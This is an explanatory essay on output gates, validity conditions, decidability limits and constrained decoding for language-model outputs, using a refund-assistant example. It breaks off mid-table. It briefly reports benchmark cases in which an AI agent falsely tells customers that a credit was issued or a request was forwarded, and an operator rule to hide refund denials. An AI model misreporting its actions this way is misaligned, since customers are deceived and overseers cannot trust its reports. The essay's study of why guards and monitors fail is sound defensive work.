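# Formal Validity Conditions on Generative Model Outputs, and Whether Checklists Can Verify Them

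## What an output gate and a validity condition are

An output gate is a software component that checks a generative model's output before it reaches a person or another system. It releases outputs that meet a set of named requirements and blocks the rest. Each requirement is a validity condition, which an output either meets or fails. For example, a bank might require that a generated payment instruction name an existing account, and a hospital might require that a generated letter about one patient contain no details about another. Engineers also use the terms "guardrail" and "guard", which cover anything from a list of banned phrases to a second model that grades the first one's answers.

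Gates exist because the way a language model produces text does not by itself guarantee that a particular output will meet a particular requirement.

### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, which begins with the user's prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length.

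A toy case with a vocabulary of three words shows the arithmetic. In the example that Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through, the text so far is "The dog chased", and the model computes a score for each candidate: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

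The number τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. At τ = 1 the formula gives probabilities of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities, so about one run in three continues with "ball" or "car". Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most probable token, and higher ones spread it more evenly.

This loop never consults an order database or a refund policy. Putting the policy in the prompt only shifts the probabilities. Suppose a model answering a refund request gives probability 0.97 to the token that begins the correct amount. Over a thousand identical requests at temperature 1, about thirty replies will begin the amount with a wrong token. Those replies will probably read as well as the others, because every later prediction takes the wrong token as given. Krishnamurthy argues that nothing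 in the computation strongly pulls the text back towards the facts.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but it does not make the output valid or even repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which an open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. A difference in the last digits is enough to swap two tokens whose scores are nearly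 equal. When the researchers rewrote the computation so that the load no longer affected it, the model gave the same answer all thousand times, though more slowly. But a repeatable model that gets a refund wrong will get it wrong every time, so repeatability does not make the output valid.

Current models sometimes give both right and wrong answers to the same prompt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models six times on each of 544 elementary questions, many of them about pictures. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the chance that at least one of four runs was right was 95.3%, and the chance that all four were right was 91.5%. The 3.8-point gap is the chance that four runs on the same question mix right answers with failures. The gap was about 24 points for OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna and less than half a point for its GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers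 kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. The results show that models mix right and wrong answers less often as they improve. Rerunning the model would not fix every error, however, because GPT-6.2 Astra tended to be wrong on every run for about 2% of the questions.

### Gates, checkers and two kinds of mistake

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats the model as a function that takes a prompt and a seed, which fixes all the random draws, and returns a finite string of text. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden strings, and a guard as a program that receives the prompt and the output and returns 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it. An output gate is a guard in this sense, and the valid outputs are the strings outside the forbidden set. If there are several validity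 conditions, an output is valid only if it meets all of them.

A checker is the program, model or person that decides whether an output meets one condition. The gate collects the checkers' verdicts and acts on them. The distinction matters because a system can check every condition without blocking the outputs that fail. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a software layer that wraps every call to a language model and tests the result against conditions written by a programmer. If a test fails, the layer sends the error message back to the model and asks it to try again, up to a set number of times. The programmer can set the layer to return the model's raw output if every attempt fails, so that the application keeps running. That may be a sensible choice for a tool that drafts text for a person to edit, but in a system that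 pays out money, a payment could go through even after a checker has found a fault.

A gate can fail by releasing an invalid output or by blocking a valid one. Amer and colleagues call a gate sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Even a useless gate can have one of these properties, since blocking everything makes it sound and releasing everything makes it permissive.

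In the earlier example, thirty of the thousand refund replies are wrong. A gate that blocks every reply stops those thirty but also 970 good ones. A gate that releases every reply is 97% accurate, yet it catches none of the wrong ones. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a gate, and the good replies it blocks need to be counted separately from the wrong replies it releases.

Soundness and permissiveness are also claims about every output the model could produce, whereas accuracy is measured on a sample. Testing can refute soundness by finding one invalid output that gets through, but it can't prove soundness, even with a million correct verdicts. A proof has to be based on how the condition is defined and how the checker is built. Such a proof is sometimes possible and sometimes impossible in principle, because no program can decide every case of some precisely stated conditions.

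### A refund assistant

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. For each request, the model produces a record with three fields: an order number, an amount and a message to the customer. If a customer wants to return a $40 kettle, the record might contain order number 48213, the amount 40.00 and the message "We have refunded $40 to your card." A gate tests the record against five conditions before the shop's software pays out the amount and sends the message.

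- FORM: the record fits the schema, a template that lists the required fields and the type of value each one holds.
- ORDER: the order number belongs to an order in the shop's database.
- AMOUNT: the refund does not exceed the price paid for that order.
- WORDING: the message contains no phrase from the shop's list of banned phrases.
- TRUTH: the message does not mislead the customer.

Checking FORM and WORDING requires only the text of the record and a schema and list that the shop wrote in advance. Checking ORDER and AMOUNT requires a database lookup, so errors in the database can make their verdicts wrong, and a record that passes today could fail tomorrow if the shop corrects an entry. A few lines of ordinary code can still check all four.

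TRUTH is harder, and a company has lost a case over it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares just after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply and bought two tickets, and the airline later refused him a partial refund. The tribunal held that a company must take reasonable care to make its statements "accurate and not misleading", rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, and awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

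The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Either way, the fault would have been hard for a checker to catch, because the reply was well formed and polite and linked to the correct policy. The checker would have had to compare the reply with that policy and work out how a customer would understand the reply.

A message can also mislead about what the system has done. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a set of tasks at the support desk of an online shop. In one, the user asks the model to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but the model has no tool that can issue one. A reply that confirms the credit is therefore false, although the same sentence would be true in a shop whose model had the right tool. In another, a wrong reply tells the customer that the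 request has gone to the finance department when nobody sent it. Checking TRUTH therefore requires the shop's policies, a log of the model's actions, and some judgement about how people read.

### Three questions that people run together

When someone reports that an output "passed", they may mean that it met the stated conditions, that those conditions capture what the shop wanted, or that the model or the person supervising it followed the prescribed procedure. None of these implies the others.

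A gate checks only whether the output meets the stated conditions. Soundness, permissiveness and exactness are relative to those conditions.

Whoever writes the conditions is responsible for whether they capture what the shop wanted. In the refund example, AMOUNT compares a refund with the price paid but ignores earlier refunds, so a customer who asks twice for the $40 can get $80, and both records satisfy AMOUNT. A case from *LedgerAgent* (2026), which presents a gate for models that call tools, shows another gap. In a simulated retail task, a customer paid for a tablet with a gift card and wants the $989.70 refunded to a credit card. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's account. The LedgerAgent gate compares the proposed refund with the order data, stops it and returns the reason to the model, which can then correct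 the payment method. The refund assistant's five conditions would allow the same refund, provided that the message described it truthfully, because the order exists, the amount is right, and no condition restricts where the money goes.

A condition can also require the wrong thing. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator's instructions forbid the model to tell customers that a refund was denied and require it to say that the request is with the finance department. If a shop turned that instruction into a condition, a gate that enforced it without error would reliably mislead customers whose refunds were denied. Amer and colleagues make the general point that even perfect compliance with a policy does not show that the policy was adequate to its purpose.

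An output may not show whether anyone followed the procedure for producing it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, and only then refund and reply. Mohammadi then planted single faults in otherwise correct runs. If the model skips the eligibility check but the customer happens to be eligible for a full refund, the payment and the reply are the same as if it had done the check. Mohammadi had another language model judge the runs. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged runs whose fault left the reply unchanged exactly as often as the clean runs they came from, so it could not tell them apart. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs.

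Conversely, in some of the planted faults every action was correct but the final reply contained an invented promise. The step-by-step judge caught one of the four invented promises every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts. The procedure told the model to assert only what its lookups supported, but the judge mostly failed to apply that instruction even though it had been given it. A shop that wants both a proper procedure and a truthful message has to check for each.

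The gap between procedure and output also separates formal conditions from checklists. A formal condition defines the set of valid outputs precisely enough that whether a given output is valid does not depend on who checks it. AMOUNT is a formal condition once the shop has defined "price paid". An item on a procedural checklist, such as "confirm that the customer is eligible", is a step or question that a person or model works through and marks as done. The mark is evidence about the output only to the extent that the work was sound.

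Two questions remain. Which validity conditions can a gate enforce exactly, by what methods and with what trade-offs? And can working through a checklist, however carefully, establish that an output is valid?

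## Which conditions a program can decide

A validity condition is decidable if there is an algorithm that takes any string, always halts, however long it takes, and correctly answers whether the string meets the condition. The shop's WORDING condition is decidable because a program can search a message for each banned phrase. Other conditions are just as precise, but no algorithm decides them. The best-known example is the condition that a given computer program eventually stops when run.

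Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string given a suitable prompt and seed, an exact gate exists if and only if the condition is decidable. If the condition is undecidable, every gate misclassifies infinitely many outputs. A sound gate blocks infinitely many valid outputs, and a permissive gate releases infinitely many invalid ones.

The assumption that a model can produce every string is false for deployed models, because they all have a length limit. Apart from that limit, the assumption is fairly mild. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model that draws from its whole vocabulary could in principle write anything. The impossibility result also holds under the weaker assumption that the model can produce one particular infinite family of strings, such as the programs in the halting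 argument below.

### Why an exact gate needs a decidable condition

If an algorithm decides the condition, an exact gate is easy to build. The gate runs the algorithm on each output and blocks any output that fails.

Conversely, any condition with an exact gate is decidable, so an undecidable condition has no exact gate. The gate takes a prompt and an output, and its verdict is guaranteed to be correct only if the model can produce that output on that prompt. To decide whether an arbitrary string w is valid, we therefore first find a prompt that can lead to w. We list all pairs of a prompt and a seed in a fixed order and run the model on each pair until it produces w. The search must end because the model can produce every string. We then give the gate that prompt and w, and its verdict is correct. This algorithm would be extremely slow, but the definition of decidability sets no time limit.

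A gate for an undecidable condition must be wrong about infinitely many strings. Suppose it were wrong about only twelve. A programmer could put those twelve in a table with the correct verdicts and have the software check the table before running the gate. The patched procedure would decide the condition, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any finite number of errors, even if nobody knows which strings they are, because the contradiction requires only that a correct table exist. A sound gate never releases an invalid output, so all its errors are valid outputs that it blocks.

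The proof doesn't depend on how the gate works internally, so the result also covers a gate that is itself a language model. Amer and colleagues show that any gate that uses coin tosses but always reaches a verdict is wrong with probability at least one half on some output. Otherwise, a program could decide the condition by working through every possible sequence of tosses and taking the more probable verdict.

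### From banned phrases to the behaviour of programs

Conditions on the form of a text are the easiest to decide. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one character at a time, can check for banned phrases. Its state records how much of each phrase the latest characters match, and it needs one step per character. It can also use a little context, for example to ban "refund" unless "request" directly follows. Checking that brackets nest correctly to any depth requires more memory than a finite automaton has, but ordinary programs do it routinely.

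Truth is harder for a program to decide, even for sentences about whole numbers that use only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical words such as "not" and "for every". A program can check "12 × 12 = 144" by calculating, but it cannot confirm "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" by trying every case, because there are infinitely many. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list all the true sentences of this kind and no false ones. A program that decided truth could produce that list by testing every sentence and printing the true ones. So no program can decide a condition that rules out every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one. If the sentences use addition but not multiplication, however, an algorithm can decide all of them, including simple claims such as "$40 less a $5 fee is $35".

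For outputs that are themselves programs, the obstacle is the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program, whether it halts when given its own text as input. If such a program H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H on it. D would loop forever if H outputs that the program halts, and stop if H outputs that it doesn't. Given its own text, D would then halt exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H would be wrong about D.

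The same obstacle defeats a gate that has to judge generated code by what the code will do. Suppose that a model writes scripts for the shop, and that a checker could decide whether a script will ever delete the order database. Take any program e. We can mechanically write a script that does the following:

1. Simulate e running on its own text, without touching anything outside the simulation.
2. If the simulation ends, delete the order database.

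The script deletes the database if e halts, and does nothing if e runs forever. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on the script to determine whether e halts. Since we can write such a script for every e, the checker would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this. Any condition that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, is undecidable if some programs meet it and others don't. Rice judged programs by the results they return. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the actions a program performs, because a program can do damage without returning a result. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to censoring outputs that describe programs, though they concede that it does not strictly apply to outputs of bounded length.

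Anyone who runs a harmful script in isolation for long enough will eventually see the harmful action. But if no harmful action has occurred after a week, the script may be harmless or may not have reached it yet.

Gates are programs too, so the halting problem also limits what an auditor can do. Suppose a tool could read the code of any gate and decide whether it is sound for WORDING. For any program e, we could write a gate that releases a message of n characters exactly when e halts within n steps. If e never halts, this gate blocks everything and is sound. If e halts, the gate releases every message above a certain length, including some with banned phrases, so it is unsound. The tool would again solve the halting problem. So no tool can audit every gate, even for a condition as simple as WORDING, although a programmer can still prove that a particular gate is sound.

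Amer and colleagues also consider outputs that cause harm through whoever reads them. They imagine a recipient who can receive any program as a message and will carry it out exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Deciding which messages lead this recipient to a harmful action is as hard as deciding which programs perform one, so it is impossible in general. Real people make mistakes, give up and refuse, and Amer and colleagues state that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

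### Where the refund conditions fall

For any given state of the shop's database, ordinary code can decide FORM, ORDER, AMOUNT and WORDING, so these four conditions have exact gates.

To check AMOUNT, a program only has to determine whether the 40.00 in a finished record is more than the customer paid for the kettle. Determining whether an agent will ever exceed its refund limit is much harder. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a paper on governing autonomous systems, gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that Rice's theorem makes undecidable, which is correct if the agent is an arbitrary program and the property covers everything it will ever do. A shop that checks every record before paying doesn't need to predict what the assistant will do next.

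The theorem does not yet apply to TRUTH, because it concerns a set of strings and the shop has not defined which strings meet this condition. "The message does not mislead the customer" does not specify which facts count or who decides when sources disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a definition would have to supply. In one of its examples, a model has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked for Holmes's address, replies that he is fictional and has none. The reply is wrong if it is judged against the passage, but right if it is judged against the real world.

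Their definition needs a reference world W, which fixes what is true, and a view function, which selects the part of that world relevant to the input. It also needs a conflict policy P for cases where sources disagree, and a way to break the output y into separate claims C(y). Each claim c then counts as true, false or unknown, given the input x. The output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

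y hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false,

where T is the function that assigns a truth value to each claim under W and P.

The shop would have to make each of these choices for "We have refunded $40 to your card." If the reference world is the shop's payment log, the sentence is true as soon as the software sends the instruction. If it is the customer's bank account, the sentence is false until the money arrives. If the website allows returns for 30 days but the order confirmation allows 60, the conflict policy has to specify which period applies. The shop also has to decide how to split a message into claims. Liu and colleagues would test "70% likely" but not a bare "likely", because only the statement with a number is specific enough to be false. Since a gate can only block or release a message, the shop needs a rule for claims whose truth is unknown.

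With all this settled, the condition might well be decidable. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark, uses artificial environments whose facts are fully specified, so its questions have definite answers. A shop could partly achieve this by limiting messages to claims it can look up in its own records. The resulting condition would still be narrower than TRUTH, because a message that offers store credit but leaves out the customer's right to a cash refund may contain no false claim and still mislead.

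The TRUTH condition, as the shop wrote it, is therefore neither decidable nor undecidable. Amer and colleagues take each policy as given and treat its specification as a separate question, but they point out that the specification determines whether a gate can enforce the policy exactly.

### Outputs of limited length

A maximum output length makes the set of possible outputs finite, and every condition on a finite set is decidable. A table listing each possible output with its correct verdict is an exact gate. So the impossibility theorem does not apply to models with a fixed length limit, and every deployed model has one.

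A gate can exist for every length limit without anyone being able to build it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to build the table. For an undecidable condition, no algorithm can take a length limit and return a correct gate for it. If one could, we could decide any string by generating the gate for its length and running it on the string. A particular gate may still take little compute, as the one for WORDING does, but a gate's existence is no evidence of this. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives cryptographic reasons why an efficient filter may not exist.

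The busy beaver problem shows that an exact check can exist before anyone knows how to write it. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple computers that move along a tape of symbols and follow a fixed table of rules, with one part of the table for each of the machine's states. Suppose a gate must block every description of a machine that halts when started on a blank tape. No gate can do this exactly for machines of all sizes. But suppose the model can only describe machines with five states and two symbols. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that if such a machine halts, it does so within 47,176,870 steps. Now that this limit is known, an exact gate can run the machine for that many steps and block the description if the machine has halted.

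Proving this meant classifying 181,385,789 machines, which together cover all 16.7 trillion possible rule tables. The collaboration's algorithms settled nearly all of them, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of those proofs is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, the program that checked the whole argument. Other researchers had found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps back in 1989. Anyone could have written the gate with the right number after that, but nobody could show that the number was exact until the Coq proof appeared in 2024.

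No one can yet build the gate for machines with one more state. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state problem as unsolved and describes a machine called Antihydra. Whether Antihydra halts depends on a hard question about the result of repeating a simple arithmetic rule. With larger machines, the difficulty is one of principle. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof from them can show this. A correct table of verdicts for 748-state machines exists, but no proof from those axioms could show that it is correct.

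### Programs with limited running time

A limit on how long programs run can also make their behaviour decidable. If every script the model writes must finish within a number of steps that the checker can work out from the script's text, the checker can run the script in isolation on the intended input and see what it does. Restricting only the scripts' format, for example by requiring a header or a particular file type, has no such effect, because it does not limit what they can compute.

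A condition can also contain its own time limit. "Does not delete the database within its first 1,000 steps" is decidable, because a checker can run the script for 1,000 steps. Rice's theorem does not cover this condition, since two scripts that perform the same actions at different speeds may get different verdicts. A script could still delete the database at step 1,001, so the shop would also need to stop every script at step 1,000.

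Rice's theorem is about the behaviour of programs, so it does not support McCann's (2026) conclusion in *The Two Boundaries*, a paper from the company Mashin, that no content filter can determine in general whether an output violates a semantic constraint. Many conditions on meaning are decidable, including AMOUNT and the truth of arithmetic sentences without multiplication. McCann does accept that restricting agents to a simpler language can make their behaviour decidable, though it limits what they can do. He also rightly warns that with N tools, M possible parameter values and K steps, the number of cases can grow as M^(NK). Three tools, ten values and five steps already give 10^15 cases.

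### Errors that almost never happen

A gate can be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still make almost no mistakes in use, as Amer and colleagues prove. Suppose the model produces each possible string with some fixed probability. If we add up these probabilities one string at a time, the total approaches 1, so it passes 0.99 after finitely many strings. Let U be the set of these strings. A gate that releases the valid members of U and blocks everything else is sound, and the chance that it blocks a valid output is less than 1%. The same construction works for any smaller positive target and for every condition, including undecidable ones.

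A shop could do this in practice if its assistant mostly repeated itself. If 2,000 messages made up 99% of what the assistant wrote, staff could review them once and the gate could release only the ones they had approved. Free-form messages would be far too numerous to review. The construction also assumes that someone knows which members of U are valid, and for an undecidable condition no single algorithm can determine this for every possible U. The argument does establish that undecidability alone puts no lower limit on a gate's average error.

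Even the halting problem can be easy on average. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end. They found an algorithm that decides whether a program halts for nearly all n-state programs, with the share approaching 100% as n grows. Nearly all of these programs run off the end of the tape before repeating a state, so a short simulation is enough.

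The result depends heavily on the choice of machine. The argument fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, and Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, described that case as still open. The programs that are easy to decide are the majority, but they also have no practical use. A gate's low error rate on one mix of outputs is therefore weak evidence about its error rate on another.

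A gate's errors matter most when someone is trying to get an invalid output through. Suppose a fraction α of requests come from attackers, each attacker gets an invalid output past the gate with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per request is then at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the gate errs in ordinary use. If one refund request in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and takes at least $1,000, the shop loses at least 50 cents per request on average. The same calculation applies to decidable conditions when the gate is not sound. For a requirement that no gate can enforce exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate, and stating the kind of use and the kind of attacker for which that rate is supposed to hold.

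## How constrained decoding enforces a condition during generation

Constrained decoding enforces a condition while the model is generating, whereas a gate can block a bad output after the model has finished. At each step, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would make a valid output impossible, so the model cannot complete an invalid one. Only the model's operator can apply this method, because it requires changing the token probabilities. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer it in their own services under names such as "Structured Outputs".

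### Masking tokens step by step

Let L be the set of valid outputs and y the text so far. Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026), in *SEM-CTRL*, define the allowed next tokens as those that keep a valid completion possible:

C(y) = { v : some output in L begins with y followed by v }

If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the software draws from new probabilities q(v):

q(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in C(y)} p(u) if v is in C(y), and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

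The end marker is in C(y) only when y is already a complete valid output. The software proceeds as follows:

1. Before generation starts, it compiles the condition into an automaton or a parser. The state of either one determines what may come next.
2. At each step, it uses the state to work out which tokens are in C(y). The result is the mask, a yes or no for every token in the vocabulary.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
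4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token.
5. It feeds the token's characters to the parser and returns to step 2, unless the token was the end marker.

Suppose the refund assistant should write `{"order": 48213, "amount": 40.00, "message": "We have refunded $40 to your card."}`, and the schema fixes the order of the three fields. For the first token, the model might give probability 0.6 to `{"`, 0.1 to `{` and 0.3 to `Sure`, which would begin a chatty reply. No valid record begins with "Sure", so the mask removes that token. The other two probabilities are then divided by their sum, 0.7, which raises them to about 0.86 and 0.14.

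Suppose the software samples `{"`. The grammar has separate symbols for the brace and the quotation mark, but the model has one token for the pair, so the parser advances over both at once. The name "order" must come next, so the mask allows the tokens `order`, `ord` and `o` but not `amount`. A few steps later, the order number is one grammar symbol but may take two tokens, `482` and `13`. After `482`, the mask allows both more digits and a comma, because 482 is already a well-formed number, so only the model's probabilities favour the right continuation.

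Computing the mask is the slow part. The naive method parses the whole text again for every candidate token at every step, as *GRID* (2026) points out. Faster engines compute most of the mask in advance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2* that most tokens in a given parser state are either always or never acceptable, so the engine can store those results and then check only the few tokens that depend on context. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the token `}}` as an example in *DConstrain*. The first brace closes an inner object, but the second is acceptable only if the outer object already has all its required fields.

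The way a grammar is written can also affect how much computation the parser does, even when the resulting mask is the same. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars for the same set of outputs always give the same mask. For example, one grammar might define a text as a character followed by a shorter text, and another as two texts joined together. With the first, a parser can do a constant amount of work per token. With the second, a parser that tracks every way to divide the text does work per token that grows with the square of the text's length.

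### Regular, context-free and context-sensitive conditions

The refund record is in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and JSON Schema is the usual language for describing such records. In an article on the standard's website (JSON Schema, 2025), the company .txt, which makes a constrained-decoding engine, sorts the standard's features by the kind of memory they require.

Regular conditions need only a finite automaton. They include "the amount is a number", "the status is one of these three words" and simple patterns such as a date format.

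Context-free conditions, such as correct nesting to any depth, need a stack as well. When an inner object opens, the parser adds an entry that records where to resume in the outer one, and it removes the entry when the inner object closes.

Context-sensitive conditions need a further record of what the text already contains. The standard example in formal language theory is a run of a's followed by equally long runs of b's and c's. A parser can use its stack to match the b's against the a's, but doing so removes the a's from the stack, so it has nothing left to count the c's against. In JSON Schema, such conditions include requiring a gift-card number only if the refund method is "gift card", and forbidding duplicates in a list. According to the .txt article, no engine enforced either kind of rule during generation as of December 2025.

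When a dependency involves only a few possible values, a programmer can avoid the extra memory by listing every case as a separate alternative, but the number of cases grows quickly. Cao and colleagues prove that a finite automaton needs at least 2^k states to handle a record with k required fields in any order, because each set of fields already written leaves a different set still to write. Three fields give 8 sets, and 20 give more than a million. A context-free grammar for the same records also grows exponentially. An ordinary program needs only k bits of memory, one for each field, and the DConstrain system keeps that memory outside the grammar.

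Some earlier engines avoided the growth by fixing the order of the fields. Such an engine is sound but not permissive, since it blocks valid records whose fields come in another order. In Cao and colleagues' function-calling tests, fixing the order reduced the share of tasks that a model called DiffusionGemma completed correctly from 82% to 37%.

DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Masking each position separately is not enough for such models, because two tokens can each be acceptable on their own and still be incompatible. DConstrain builds a graph of all the compatible combinations across a block of text and selects a whole path through it.

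### Enforcing types, scope and task rules

Generated programs have to meet conditions that no context-free grammar can express, such as using only variables that exist. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, enforce these conditions for sLua, a simplified version of the programming language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. Their software keeps a table of the variables defined so far. When the program needs a string, the software looks up which variables and functions can supply one and builds a small grammar that allows only those. A single token, such as `({`, can contain the end of a segment covered by one grammar and the start of a segment covered by the next. When this happens, the software removes the token and requires the next one to begin with the parenthesis.

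The researchers used constrained decoding to write scripts for a video game during play, when no programmer can fix a mistake. They also banned recursive functions and capped loop iterations in the scripting language, so that Rice's theorem does not apply and every finished script provably halts and runs without errors.

In the test, each method generated a themed set of character abilities ten times for each of eight prompts. With constraints, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder failed only when it ran past 1,500 tokens, usually because it was repeating itself endlessly. Unconstrained models typically failed by inventing variables or making syntax errors.

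Despite the guarantee, the constrained scripts did not score best. A language model graded all the scripts, and when each method could correct failed code, 33 of the 80 constrained runs scored 90 or more, compared with 38 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model used without constraints. Constraints also slowed Qwen from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second.

SEM-CTRL enforces rules about a task by combining a context-free grammar with logical rules and a set of facts. A solver checks each candidate token against these conditions. One of the test tasks is Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which an agent restacks coloured blocks to reach a target arrangement. The grammar ensures that every line is a well-formed action, and the logical rules forbid moves such as picking up a block while holding another.

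Albinhassan and colleagues compared these levels of control on 50 Blocksworld problems with two Llama models, one with a billion parameters and one with 70 billion:

| Method | Small model: follows the rules | Small model: solves the problem | Large model: follows the rules | Large model: solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 0% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Grammar and rules | 100% | 6% | 100% | 40% |
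| Grammar, rules and search | 100% | 76% | 100% | 98% |

With the grammar alone, all the small model's plans were well formed but none was executable. With the rules, every plan was executable but few reached the goal, because an agent can keep picking up a block and putting it down without breaking a rule. The large gain came from the search, which tries many valid continuations and scores each by its distance from the goal. The search needs a formula for that distance, and one exists for stacking blocks but not for judging whether a message misleads a customer. Checking the rules with the large model took an average of 36 seconds per problem, and the time grows exponentially in the worst case.

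### What the guarantee covers and how it fails

Alpay and Senturk state that if the software computes the mask correctly, every output that ends with the end marker is in L. Constrained decoding is sound in this sense because the mask allows only tokens that keep a valid completion possible, and allows the end marker only when the text is complete. It is also permissive, because the mask never removes a token that a valid output needs, so a model that draws from its whole vocabulary can still produce every valid output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not ensure that generation ends or that the output has the right meaning.

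Truncation is the most common way to lose the guarantee. If the length limit cuts off the refund record after "We have refunded", the text lacks its closing quotation mark and brace, so it violates the schema. Generation software often returns such a fragment as if it were an ordinary result. The gate should therefore block any output whose generation did not end with the end marker.

A model that repeats itself endlessly also reaches the limit, and a mask allows this in any text field without a maximum length. The shop can prevent this by setting a maximum message length in the schema. It should also limit the blank space between fields, since JSON allows any amount. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that JSON Schema has no rule about blank space, so different engines can give different outputs for the same schema.

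Generation reaches a dead end when no token is left to draw. The definition of C(y) rules this out, but other settings can still cause it. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) had GPT-2, a small, old model, write a number consisting of "0." followed by more digits. At each step they kept only the model's 200 most probable tokens, a widely used kind of filter, and then applied the mask. If the first digit after the point was between 1 and 5, the only token left was the end marker. After any other digit, none of the 200 tokens fitted the format, and generation failed. This happened with probability 0.43, although the format allowed any digit at that point. Applying the mask before the filter avoids the problem. The paper's own solution is to go back, forbid the token that led to the dead end and draw another.

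Dead ends also arise if the software checks only that the text hasn't broken any rules so far. In a sudoku, a digit can obey every rule when the player writes it and still make the puzzle unsolvable. C(y) requires that a valid completion exists, which can be much harder to check.

Even a flawless engine will enforce mistakes in its grammar. If the shop's schema requires only that the amount be a number, the record may contain −40.00. That amount also satisfies AMOUNT, because it does not exceed the price paid, and a carelessly written payment program might charge the customer $40.

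### Schema coverage and speed

An engine may also fail to enforce the whole schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six engines. They call an engine under-constrained if it allows records that violate the schema and over-constrained if it rejects records that satisfy it. In the terms used for gates, an under-constrained engine is unsound and an over-constrained engine is not permissive.

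The table gives their results for two groups of schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub. "Accepted" is the share of schemas the engine processed without error, and "valid" is the share for which it then produced a valid record.

| Engine | 30–100 fields: accepted | 30–100 fields: valid | 100–500 fields: accepted | 100–500 fields: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
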